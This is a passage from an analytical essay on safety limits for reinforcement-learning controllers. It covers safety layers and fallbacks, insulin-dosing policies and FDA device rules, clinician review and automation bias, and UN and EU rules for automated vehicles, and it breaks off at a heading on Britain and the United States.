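Many fallbacks depend on a fail-safe state, in which the machine can safely do nothing. The safety case outlined in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) relies partly on the system's ability to move safely into such a state. A cleaning machine can do this by stopping. But a patient in shock may die if the pump stops delivering the drug that maintains her blood pressure, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. In these cases the fallback has to be another active controller,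 which can also fail.

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) tested a recovery controller on simulated legged robots. The controller took over whenever a robot left the region that the designers considered safe. During training, the robots fell 21 to 255 times less often than with an ordinary algorithm. But on one four-legged robot, 8.7% of recoveries still ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate on the easiest robot. A fallback with that failure rate could not support an integrity claim in a hospital.

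A layer can also fail because its model or sensors are wrong. If the station floor is wet and the cleaning machine can slow by only 0.5 m/s², it needs 1.21 m to stop from 1.1 m/s. The override begins with 0.895 m left, so the machine hits the suitcase at about 0.56 m/s even though the layer worked as designed. The check also assumes that the obstacle stays still. If a person were walking towards the machine at 1.5 m/s, the first decision would need about 2.7 m of room instead of 0.91 m. The designers can plan for wet floors and moving people, but the machine will then move slowly much more of the time.

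Glucose is harder to predict than braking. Kwon and colleagues built a layer that forecasts glucose for several possible actions and penalises any predicted to take it below 80 mg/dL, which is 10 mg/dL above the usual threshold for low glucose. They proved that an action that avoids the penalty keeps glucose above 70 mg/dL with a probability of at least 1 − α, provided the forecast is more than 10 mg/dL too high in at most a fraction α of cases. In simulation, the average forecast error over two hours was under 3 mg/dL. For patients with type 2 diabetes who used a pump, the layer raised the Lagrangian policy's time in the healthy range by 14 percentage points, to 93%.

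But an unannounced meal can make the forecast useless. The layer also makes penalised actions less likely instead of blocking them, so the proof doesn't cover every action the controller takes. Kwon and colleagues switched off the predictive check between 60 and 80 mg/dL because it overreacted to small errors there. A glucose of 65 mg/dL is already low, so the check is off when a patient might need it.

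Kwon and colleagues also tested a simpler layer with fixed rules, and it often did worse than no layer at all. Large correction doses of insulin for high glucose lowered it too far. The layer then recommended carbohydrates, and glucose rose again.

Frequent overrides can also cancel the benefit of the policy. A policy that doesn't account for the safety layer may keep proposing actions that the layer blocks, so the machine jerks between the policy's actions and the layer's corrections, which engineers call *chattering*. Bragg and Habli warn that excessive constraints may reduce overall safety. A cleaning machine that brakes for every passer-by leaves spills on the floor for people to slip on. A safety case should therefore state how often the layer may intervene, and the company should investigate if the rate rises, since either the policy or its surroundings may have changed.

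### What safety costs in performance

Recent experiments have found small losses of performance, or none.

| Comparison | Change in safety | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| *Saute RL* against a Lagrangian method, car navigation | Average cost fell from 16.65 to 0.22 | Reward fell from 2.91 to 2.81 |
| Zhang and colleagues against the earlier update from Stooke and colleagues, swimming robot | Violation rate fell from 28% to 14% | Reward fell from 30.1 to 29.4 |
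| Simulated stopping check by Oh and colleagues against training without a layer | No violations | Same or higher return |
| Recovery controller by Daneshmand and colleagues against ordinary training | 21 to 255 times fewer falls | Same or higher reward |

A loss of 2% or 3% would be well worth accepting in most sectors, but these figures come from simulations, mostly without other people whose movements the controller had to predict. In *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning with Formal Methods* (Krasowski, 2024), a vehicle under a hard guarantee has to slow down to let another one pass, and reaches its goal later. The loss probably depends less on the algorithm than on how much uncertainty the layer has to allow for, as the jump from 0.91 m to 2.7 m shows.

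### Turning a total budget into a limit at each step

A cost limit usually applies to a whole episode, but a safety layer has to judge one action at a time. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, converts one into the other by dividing what is left of the budget by the number of steps left:

limit for this step = remaining budget ÷ remaining steps

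Suppose a car is allowed a total cost of 10 over 100 steps, where the cost measures how close it gets to other vehicles. The limit starts at 0.1 per step. If the car has accumulated 8 after 50 steps, it has 2 left for the remaining 50, so the limit drops to 0.04 per step. The layer then multiplies this limit by a factor between 0 and 1, which gets smaller in dense or rapidly changing traffic. At a factor of 0.5, the limit would be 0.02. If an action would exceed the limit, the layer replaces it with a safer one.

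No step can use more than an even share of what remains of the budget, so the total can't exceed it. This is a hard constraint on each episode, which is much stronger than the limit on the average that a Lagrangian method aims for. It depends on the layer correctly predicting how much of the budget each action will use and always having an acceptable alternative, both of which Tomashevskiy assumes.

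In four simulated driving tasks, each with four levels of change in the traffic, the method reduced the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069, about 92%. But with the greatest changes in traffic on the merging task, the rate fell only from 0.0254 to 0.0198. Tomashevskiy compared the method only with a policy that had no safety layer, so the results don't show whether an ordinary fixed limit would have done as well. The paper also gives no figures for lost reward or for how often the layer intervened.

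The formula is flawed because it loosens the limit when the budget goes unused. Suppose a designer allows two collisions in 1,000 steps and counts each as a cost of 1. The limit starts at 0.002, which rules out any collision. If none happens, the limit rises to about 2 by the last step, and the layer would let the car crash. A cost based on distance makes the effect less abrupt, but the limit still loosens after a careful start, even though the danger to other road users hasn't changed. Capping the limit at its starting value would fix this.

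### Choosing between them

If the harm is small and reversible, as when a cooling controller lets an office get slightly too warm, a Lagrangian method may be enough. The company can measure the average and retrain the policy if the average drifts.

When the possible harm is severe, protection should work while the machine is running. If the danger comes from something the controller sets directly, such as the force of a robot arm, a restricted action space is better because it doesn't require predicting what other people will do. If the danger depends on the surroundings and the machine can reach a safe state in time, a safety layer is more suitable. How far ahead the layer must predict depends on the process, from just over a second for the cleaning machine to hours for insulin.

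The hardest case is when a failure could cause severe harm and the system has no safe state to fall back on. The designers can leave a conventional controller in charge and let the learned policy adjust its output only within a band narrow enough for the patient or aircraft to survive the worst adjustment. This gives up much of what the policy might have gained. If a band that narrow would make the policy useless, the policy should only advise a person who has time to reject its suggestions. If no one would have time, the policy should not be used.

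## How strict are the limits in medicine?

A medical controller usually treats one patient at a time. That patient is already ill, so withholding treatment is dangerous too. She has normally consented to the treatment and benefits from it. Many drugs take minutes or hours to act, which makes a wrong dose hard to spot at first but often gives a doctor, a nurse or the patient time to correct it. These conditions support looser limits than a bystander exposed to the risk could reasonably demand, although a sleeping or sedated patient can't correct a wrong dose herself.

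The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may go on sale, mainly asks whether an insulin controller is about as safe and effective as existing treatment, or as a similar device already on sale. It is strict about the evidence, but it sets no numerical limit on the harm the controller may do.

### Device classes

US law sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices need only meet the general controls that apply to every device, such as registration and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices must also meet *special controls* written for their type. Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route to sale.

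A new type of device starts in class III whatever its risk, so the class reflects unfamiliarity as well as danger. The maker can ask the FDA to move it to a lower class. Tandem Diabetes Care did this in July 2019 for Control-IQ, software that reads a glucose sensor and adjusts an insulin pump, and the FDA agreed five months later. The FDA wrote that decision into the regulations in *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). ("Interoperable" means designed to work with separate sensors and pumps.) Makers of similar software can now use the shorter 510(k) route by showing that their device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale.

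The European Union classifies such products more strictly than the United States does. Its 2017 Medical Device Regulation puts closed-loop systems, which measure the patient and adjust the treatment themselves, in the EU's class III. The classifications differ because the FDA uses class II wherever special controls can make a device reasonably safe, while the European rule depends on what the device does.

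### What the special controls require

The special controls for insulin controllers mix limits on what the software may do with demands for evidence and information.

| Requirement | Kind |
|---|---|
| Accept glucose readings only from a type of sensor the FDA has cleared or specifically accepted | Limit on behaviour |
| Send doses only to a type of pump the FDA has cleared or specifically accepted | Limit on behaviour |
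| Keep treatment safe when a connection drops or data fall outside the specified bounds | Limit on behaviour |
| Provide clinical data that represent the intended patients and realistic use | Evidence |
| Show in a study that intended users can operate the device safely | Evidence |
| Trace every hazard to a control, and validate that control in the final design | Evidence |
| Collect data after sale on rare harms, if the FDA considers it necessary | Evidence |
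| Log commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections | Record-keeping |
| Train patients and clinicians | Information |
| State on the label how often severe low glucose occurred in the clinical study | Information |
| Warn against use in children, except where data show it is safe | Information, and in effect a limit on the operating domain |

The regulation doesn't cap the size of a dose or the time a patient may spend with low glucose. Instead, it uses the phrase "appropriate, as determined by FDA" ten times. In the terms of a constrained Markov decision process, it specifies much of how to measure the cost but leaves the cost limit d to the agency's judgement. The FDA can therefore treat a toddler and a healthy adult differently without rewriting the rule, but designers and patients can't look up how much harm is allowed.

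### How much harm the FDA has accepted

The devices that the FDA has cleared show its limits more clearly, and they include a controller that learns in use. The FDA (2023) cleared the iLet, dosing software made by Beta Bionics, as substantially equivalent to Control-IQ. A new user enters only her body weight, and later tells the software when she eats and whether the meal is larger or smaller than usual. The software chooses a dose every five minutes and continually adapts to her needs. It uses adaptive control algorithms, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

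Both products have hard constraints on the dose:

| Cap | Control-IQ | iLet |
|---|---|---|
| Background insulin | 15 units an hour | 11.5 units an hour |
| One automatic extra dose | 6 units | 3 units, or 6 if the sensor is offline and the user enters a reading |
| One extra dose of any kind | 25 units | 30 units, or 24 for a meal |

Beta Bionics compares these caps with each other in the summary it prepared for the FDA, but does not derive them from a tolerable level of risk. The caps also do not rule out insulin stacking, since twelve automatic doses of 3 units would total 36 units in an hour.

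The main evidence for the iLet was a 13-week trial with 440 adults and children with type 1 diabetes at 16 US sites. Researchers randomly assigned them to the iLet or to their usual insulin treatment with a glucose sensor. The primary endpoint was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. Time with glucose below 54 mg/dL was a key secondary endpoint, and the safety outcomes included severe hypoglycaemia, which is low glucose that the patient needs someone else's help to treat.

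The Bionic Pancreas Research Group compared the iLet bionic pancreas with usual treatment in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022). Average HbA1c fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% with usual treatment. Time with glucose below 54 mg/dL was no worse with the iLet, within the trial's noninferiority margin. Severe hypoglycaemia occurred 17.7 times per 100 patient-years with the iLet and 10.8 times with usual treatment, a difference that was not statistically significant.

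Those rates correspond to about ten events with the iLet and three under usual treatment. With so few events, a rough calculation puts the iLet's true rate between half and six times the usual-treatment rate. The trial was large enough to show that the iLet improved average glucose, but too small to rule out an increase in the worst short-term harm. This is why the FDA's power to demand data after a device goes on sale matters.

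To compare these rates with limits in other sectors, suppose for illustration that one severe episode in 1,000 were fatal. The annual risk of death would then be about 1.8 in 10,000 with the iLet and about 1.1 in 10,000 with usual treatment. Both exceed the ceiling of 1 in 10,000 that Britain's HSE sets for people living near an industrial plant. A regulator who applied that ceiling to insulin would have to ban usual treatment as well as the controller, and patients with type 1 diabetes would die without insulin. The right starting point in medicine is therefore to compare a new device with existing treatment.

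Repeated comparison can let small losses add up, though, if every new version may be slightly worse than the last. The FDA (2025) allowed Insulet to lower the minimum glucose target in its Omnipod 5 controller from 110 to 100 mg/dL, which moves patients closer to low glucose. For clinical evidence, Insulet compared simulated trial results at the new target with real-world results at the old one, and found the simulated results no worse within a set margin. This avoided experimenting on patients, but the conclusion depends on how well the simulator reproduces rare lows. A fixed limit, such as the diabetes guideline's 1% of time below 54 mg/dL, would prevent losses from adding up over several versions.

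### The AI Clinician

Researchers have gone further in learning doses from hospital records. The best-known early example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2018). In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree about the doses.

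The team sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and the doses into 25 combinations. From about 17,000 intensive-care admissions, the algorithm learned which combination to choose every four hours, with the aim of increasing survival. When the team tested the policy on records from other hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses it recommended.

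That pattern doesn't prove the recommended doses save lives. Patients who respond normally tend to get ordinary doses and survive, while a doctor may give an extreme dose because she can see the patient is dying. If the records omit what she saw, the extreme dose looks like the cause of death.

*Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which three of the AI Clinician's designers helped write, warns about this problem and about small samples. Some evaluation methods rely on patients whose doctors acted as the policy would have, and few patients' treatment matches the policy for long. If doctors agree with the policy on half of all decisions, independently each time, only one patient in 1,024 matches it for ten decisions in a row, or about 17 out of 17,000 admissions.

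Later work added explicit safety requirements. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the Safety of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, defined four kinds of hazardous treatment decision in sepsis. The AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous decisions than doctors had made in three of the four categories, with no clear difference in the fourth. The team then changed the reward to penalise these hazards, which made the retrained policy safer without worsening its estimated performance. This improved on a reward for survival alone, because doctors can inspect and dispute a list of hazards. But the team still tested the policy on existing records, not on new patients.

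### GLUCOSE

In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) applied similar methods to insulin. Their policy, GLUCOSE, recommends an hourly dose during the first day after heart surgery, when stress often raises glucose even in people without diabetes. They trained it on data from 5,228 patients, then tested it on data from 920 patients at the same hospital and 649 at other hospitals.

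GLUCOSE learns the whole range of possible outcomes of a dose, not just the average, so rare lows influence what it recommends. The training method also penalises doses that go beyond what the records support. This penalty doesn't set a limit on harm, because a dose that doctors often give can still be wrong.

To measure dosing errors, the team asked two senior endocrinologists to choose doses for 20 patients, ten from each test group. The table shows the average distance from the endocrinologists' doses, in units of insulin per hour.

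| | Same hospital | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| GLUCOSE | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| Doctors who had treated the patients | 1.97 | 2.24 |
| Senior intensive-care doctors reviewing the records | 0.82 | 1.58 |

GLUCOSE matched the endocrinologists more closely than the treating doctors had. The senior reviewers matched them more closely still, but their lead over GLUCOSE was not statistically significant. The reviewers and endocrinologists also had the advantage of seeing how each patient's glucose later turned out, while GLUCOSE had only the patient's current state.

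These errors measure agreement with two experts on 20 patients, not harm. They count 2 units too many the same as 2 units too few, although the overdose is more dangerous. An average can also hide one very large mistake. GLUCOSE seems cautious, since below 180 mg/dL it recommended less insulin on average than doctors gave. The largest disagreements occurred near 140 mg/dL, where doctors in the first hospital gave an average of 5.9 units and GLUCOSE recommended 1.8. The doctors may have been giving too much, or they may have known something that wasn't in the records.

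The estimates of overall performance are weaker evidence. Desman and colleagues trained 200 versions and chose the one that scored best on the 920 test patients, so its score on those patients is biased upward. Its estimated advantage over doctors, in units of reward, was 1.29 on the test patients and 0.39 at the other hospitals. For the other hospitals, they also had to exclude 4,838 patients with unclear drug records, more than seven times as many as they kept.

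The deeper limitation is that no patient received a dose because GLUCOSE recommended it. Doctors' doses matched its recommendations 27.3% of the time in the first hospital, so hardly any patient can have received the recommended doses for a full day. The team used a second model to estimate what would have happened under GLUCOSE's recommendations, but no amount of old data can show whether those estimates are right for doses that patients did not get. Desman and colleagues therefore propose running GLUCOSE silently alongside normal care, then testing it in a clinical trial.

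### A limiter for a learned insulin policy

GLUCOSE has no separate layer to stop a bad dose. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) built one for an insulin pump in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*. Their algorithm combines a reinforcement-learned policy with *model predictive control*, which simulates the effects of several possible actions before choosing one.

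Every five minutes, the controller simulates 30 sequences of doses over the next half hour. It discards any sequence predicted to take glucose below 54 mg/dL and carries out the first dose of the best remaining one. If every sequence is unsafe, a limiter multiplies the policy's proposed dose by

k × (g / 112.5) × (g / g′)²

where g is the current glucose in mg/dL and g′ is the previous reading. The factor k is 0.8 in the late evening and 0.6 from midnight to 3 a.m., to protect patients while they sleep. If g is below 54, the limiter sets the dose to zero.

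Suppose glucose has fallen from 85 to 80 mg/dL at 1 a.m. The multiplier is 0.6 × 0.71 × 0.89, or about 0.38, so the pump delivers 38% of the proposed dose. But at a steady 56 mg/dL in the daytime, when k is presumably 1, the multiplier is still 0.5, so the pump may keep giving the patient half the proposed insulin even though her glucose is already low.

The formula can also increase the dose, so it isn't a cap. If glucose rises from 240 to 250 mg/dL, the formula multiplies the dose by about 2.4. Whether this could happen depends on the rule for discarding sequences, which the paper describes inconsistently. One passage gives only a lower threshold of 54, while another treats predictions below 70 or above 250 as unsafe. Under the second rule, high glucose could trigger the limiter and make it increase the dose. An assessor would need the maker to clarify which rule applies before looking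 at any results.

The forecast covers only 30 minutes, but insulin acts for hours, so a dose can pass the check and still cause low blood sugar later. The controller also starts using the forecast once the forecast's typical error drops below 15 mg/dL, and adds no margin for that error. A forecast of 60 mg/dL passes the 54 mg/dL rule even though the true value could easily be 45.

Huang and colleagues tested the design on ten simulated adults and ten simulated children, with 100 simulated days for each. The results for adults were:

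| | Time in range (70–180 mg/dL) | Time below 70 | Time below 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy with prediction and limiter | 72.5% | 1.52% | 0.10% |
| Standard insulin calculation | 69.9% | 0.86% | 0.09% |

The learned policy alone kept glucose in range 70.0% of the time. The standard calculation received each meal's carbohydrate content 20 minutes in advance, while the learned controller had no meal information. The gain in time in range came with more time below 70 mg/dL, though both figures are well within the diabetes guideline's limits of 4% of the time below 70 and 1% below 54.

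In children, the learned controller did worse than the standard calculation. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because children's glucose changes faster and their insulin sensitivity is higher. Under the FDA's special controls, a product with these results would have to carry a warning against use in children. That is a sensible use of an operating domain, because results in adults don't show how well the controller works in children.

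### Trials in patients

A few teams have tested dosing advice from learned controllers on real patients. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained a policy on the records of nearly 13,000 hospital patients in Shanghai. Part of the training rewarded it for imitating doctors, which kept its doses within a reasonable range. They then used its advice to treat 16 patients with type 2 diabetes for five days, and doctors reviewed each recommendation.

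Average daily glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL, and time in range rose from 61% to 86%. Time below 70 mg/dL barely changed, from 1.2% on the first day to 1.3% on the last, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia. But there was no comparison group, and many of these patients, who were admitted for poorly controlled glucose, would have improved anyway with hospital meals and daily attention.

Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, ran a randomised trial with 149 hospital patients in Shanghai, also over five days. Their system learned from health records, though they don't describe it as reinforcement learning. Patients whose doctors received its advice spent 76.4% of the time with their glucose in the target range, compared with 73.6% for patients whose doses were chosen by senior specialists unaided. The uncertainty range for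 the difference ran from 2.7 percentage points worse to 8.0 better. The team had decided in advance to accept a result up to 6 points worse, so they concluded that the system was not inferior.

No patient in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, but the trial was too short to say much about it. The 75 patients in the advice group provided at most 375 days of treatment. By the rule of three, seeing no events in that time shows only that the rate is below about 2.9 per patient per year, which is 16 times the rate in the iLet trial. To rule out a rate as high as the iLet's, the team would have needed about 1,240 such patients without a single severe event. (The two groups had different types of diabetes, so the comparison shows only the scale of the problem.)

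These trials tested the systems' advice and the doctors together, so they support using them in hospital wards where doctors check the doses, but not removing the doctors.

### Why advice faces lighter limits

A doctor who reviews each dose adds a layer of safety. If a policy recommends a dangerous dose once in 10,000 decisions and the doctor catches nine out of ten of these errors, the patient receives a dangerous dose once in 100,000 decisions. An advisory policy could therefore make ten times as many dangerous errors as an automatic one for the same risk to the patient.

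Rim (2026) notes in *SAFE_DTx*, a proposed design for treatment software, that regulators may also see a constrained advisory tool as less risky than a fully autonomous one. Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians isn't a medical device. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. That condition would be hard to meet for a neural network that, like GLUCOSE, weighs more than 70 measurements every hour.

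European rules are less lenient toward advisory software. They classify it by the worst harm that a decision based on it could cause, and put it in class III if that harm is death or irreversible damage. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the device rules and reducing their overlap with the EU's AI Act.

A looser limit for systems whose recommendations a doctor reviews is justified only if the doctor catches errors. If she caught one in ten dangerous recommendations instead of nine in ten, patients would receive nine dangerous doses in 100,000 decisions, almost as many as with no review. Doctors in the trial by Ying and colleagues adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations. In an earlier test by Wang and colleagues, doctors adopted more of the advice when they repeated their review at least two weeks later. The team interpreted this as a sign of growing trust, and it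 may have been, but we can't tell from these figures whether the doctors checked the advice and agreed with it or had stopped checking.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues tested whether doctors catch wrong advice by deliberately giving some to 27 radiologists, who believed that the suggestions came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced dropped from 82% to 45%. Reading scans isn't the same as choosing doses, but the result is a strong reason not to assume that a doctor will catch nine errors in ten.

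A maker who relies on a doctor's review should therefore measure what share of dangerous recommendations doctors catch, at the pace of a real ward and after months of mostly good advice, and use that figure in the safety case. But review isn't always practical. A doctor can check one dose a day, or perhaps one an hour in intensive care, but nobody can check the 288 decisions that an insulin pump makes each day. Such a pump needs limits strict enough for a controller that acts alone.

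The FDA may soon make the distinction more explicit for medical devices that use generative AI. It published a discussion paper on these devices in August 2026 (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the paper's proposal to assess risk on two scales: how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The same scales would suit dosing policies, as long as the first measured how much checking people actually do rather than how much the instructions require.

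### Approving updates in advance

A maker who retrains a policy must normally consider whether the change needs a new FDA review. The Omnipod review took 176 days. Since a learned policy may improve with each new batch of data, the FDA allows makers to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the original application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release the updates it describes without applying again.

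The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance that covers all the main routes to sale. It recommends that a maker's plan describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assess their likely effects. A maker may instead propose another approach that meets the law. The EU's AI Act also allows for changes that a provider has set out in advance.

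For a hospital insulin policy, the first part might permit yearly retraining on new records but not a new drug or a new group of patients. The second might require the maker to test each version on patients whose records were not used in training, and to release it only if predicted time with glucose below 54 mg/dL stayed under 1% in every age group. The third would consider risks, such as an update that helped most patients but harmed those with kidney disease.

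The release test in such a plan sets a safety limit for versions that don't exist yet, so its wording matters. If it allowed each version to add up to 0.1 percentage points to the previous version's time below 54 mg/dL, five updates could add half a point, which is half of what the guideline allows. The maker can avoid this by comparing every version with the original.

A release test can also miss rare harms, so the maker needs a way to withdraw an update quickly if reports from patients get worse. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the FDA's priorities for fiscal year 2027, so more guidance may follow.

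## How strict are the limits for road vehicles?

Consent and the time available to correct errors are both reasons to set tighter limits for road vehicles than for medical devices. People tolerate involuntary risks less readily than risks they choose, and a cyclist beside a driverless taxi has not agreed to its risks in the way that someone who wears an insulin pump has. The pump wearer also usually has minutes or hours to correct a bad dose, whereas a taxi travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 metres every second.

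However, minor collisions are so common that a ban on all of them would keep every vehicle off the road. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions (leaving out those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists) every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. A limit can also lead to more deaths if it keeps automated vehicles that are safer than human drivers off the road. Crashes killed about 39,000 people in the United States in 2024. Most regulators therefore use human driving as the standard, though they disagree about what kind of human driver should set it.

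### The global rules of 2026

A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. They cover *automated driving systems*, which do all the driving, not systems that assist a human driver. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), the forum added identical requirements to two international agreements, from 1958 and 1998. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a company with approval in one can sell the vehicle in the others. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, under which countries do not recognise each other's approvals.

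The 1958 version, UN Regulation No. 185, is due to take effect around 30 January 2027, six months after the United Nations (2026) formally notified member countries on 30 July, unless more than a fifth of them object. (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives a date about a month after the vote, which doesn't fit this procedure.) The 1998 version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, has been on the UN's register since the day of the vote, but it doesn't bind any manufacturer until a country writes it into national law. A country that decides it can't do so must explain why in writing, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA.

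The draft global regulation's central requirement is that an automated driving system pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). To show this, a manufacturer must run an audited *safety management system*, meaning company procedures covering the vehicle from design to retirement. It must also submit a safety case, show that its simulators and test tracks give credible results, fit a data recorder, and report serious incidents once the vehicles are in use.

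The rules set no numerical limit on harm. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, quotes a clause from the January draft that comes close to a hard constraint: "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The clause covers only collisions that the ADS causes, so a car that stops at a red light and is hit from behind has not broken it, even if its passengers are hurt. A cost limit in a constrained Markov decision process is different because it usually limits harm, whoever is to blame.

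According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. Deaths are too rare to be a useful early warning, so the European Commission has proposed monitoring risky behaviour as well. In a paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026), it tested two measures on recordings of human driving that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The time left before a collision at current speeds scored 0.832. Measures this accurate could show that a fleet is becoming less safe before anyone dies, but they would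 also raise many false alarms, because normal driving is vastly more common than crashing.

### Who is the competent and careful driver?

The human benchmark is hard to measure because accident statistics cover all drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, and that a fifth of those miles are driven by impaired or distracted people, who crash three times as often as the rest. The remaining, careful drivers then have about 2.9 crashes per million miles. A system with a rate of 3.5 would be safer than the average driver but would still fail the UN standard.

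Location matters even more. Waymo's estimates of the human rate on the kinds of streets where it operates range from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. A system with a rate of 3 would have about 50% more injury crashes per mile than human drivers in Phoenix, but fewer than half as many in San Francisco.

On 31 May 2026, a few weeks before the vote, the UK proposed guidance on the problem. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the UK wanted manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the benchmark, taking national differences into account. The UK mentioned two approaches. One compares the system with a reference driver, which might be a computer model of an alert person or data on real drivers. The other starts from behaviour and could involve checking, for instance, whether the system slows down beside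 parked vans as a careful driver would.

A later proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs also lists as *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers may combine approaches, none of which is presumed better than another, but they must take care in choosing and interpreting data about drivers. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the latest full guidance document dates from 13 November 2026, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027. The regulation should therefore take effect about two months before the agreed explanation of its main standard.

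Allowing several methods is sensible while nobody knows which is best. But it lets a company pick the method that its vehicle passes most easily, so two approved vehicles may have met quite different limits. Approval authorities could reduce this problem by requiring each company to publish its reference driver and its vehicle's results under at least one other method.

### The European Union's numbers

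The EU's rules are more specific. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. This is a version of GAMAB, the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe overall as an existing one.

A footnote in the second annex gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, which manufacturers could consider when they bring a system to market. The limit is based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable.

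At an average of 25 miles an hour, a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths an hour equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a third of the American rate of 1.2. By the rule of three, a company would need 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its vehicles meet the limit. The limit is also per vehicle, so the total harm grows with the fleet. The International Energy Agency forecasts up to three million robotaxis worldwide by 2035. If each drove ten hours a day and just met the limit, they would cause about 1,100 deaths a year. Human drivers might cause three times as many on the same journeys, but the total still matters, as HSE argued about nuclear reactors.

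The third annex contains limits on behaviour, which are much easier to test. One covers a vehicle or cyclist that cuts in front of the automated vehicle. The automated vehicle has to avoid a collision if the time left before impact, at current speeds, is at least

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the speed at which it is closing on the other road user, β is its strongest braking, ρ is its reaction time and τ is the time its brakes take to reach full force. For an ordinary vehicle, the regulation assumes 6 m/s², 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. Where passengers are standing or unbelted, it assumes gentler braking of 2.4 m/s² for vehicles that cut in, because hard braking would throw the passengers forward.

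| Closing speed | Ordinary vehicle must avoid a crash with at least | Vehicle with standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s | 1.32 s |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s | 2.47 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 3.63 s |

Few people could meet the limit for ordinary vehicles. Elsewhere, the same annex allows human drivers 1.5 seconds to react. A driver that slow, with the same brakes, would need about 3.0 seconds at a closing speed of 60 km/h instead of 1.64. Even an alert driver can't react in a tenth of a second. The EU therefore requires automated vehicles to match human drivers overall and to beat them easily where machines have a natural advantage. HSE similarly set a stricter benchmark for nuclear stations partly because their engineers could meet it.

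The limits that protect pedestrians depend on whether the vehicle can detect them. In town, at up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting anyone who crosses in plain view at walking pace. If the person was hidden, it only has to cut its speed at impact by 20 km/h. For pedestrians and cyclists, the regulation assumes braking of 6 m/s² even when passengers are standing, so it puts the lives of people outside the vehicle ahead of a smooth ride for passengers. It also forbids designers to make the protection of people outside secondary to that of the occupants.

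The EU also limits registrations under its scheme for small production runs to 1,500 a year for each vehicle type. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited production possible only for cars that park themselves. These cars may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with anyone or anything in their path. Requiring zero collisions is realistic at that speed because a car can stop within a few metres, but it would be unrealistic on an open road.

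### Britain and the United States

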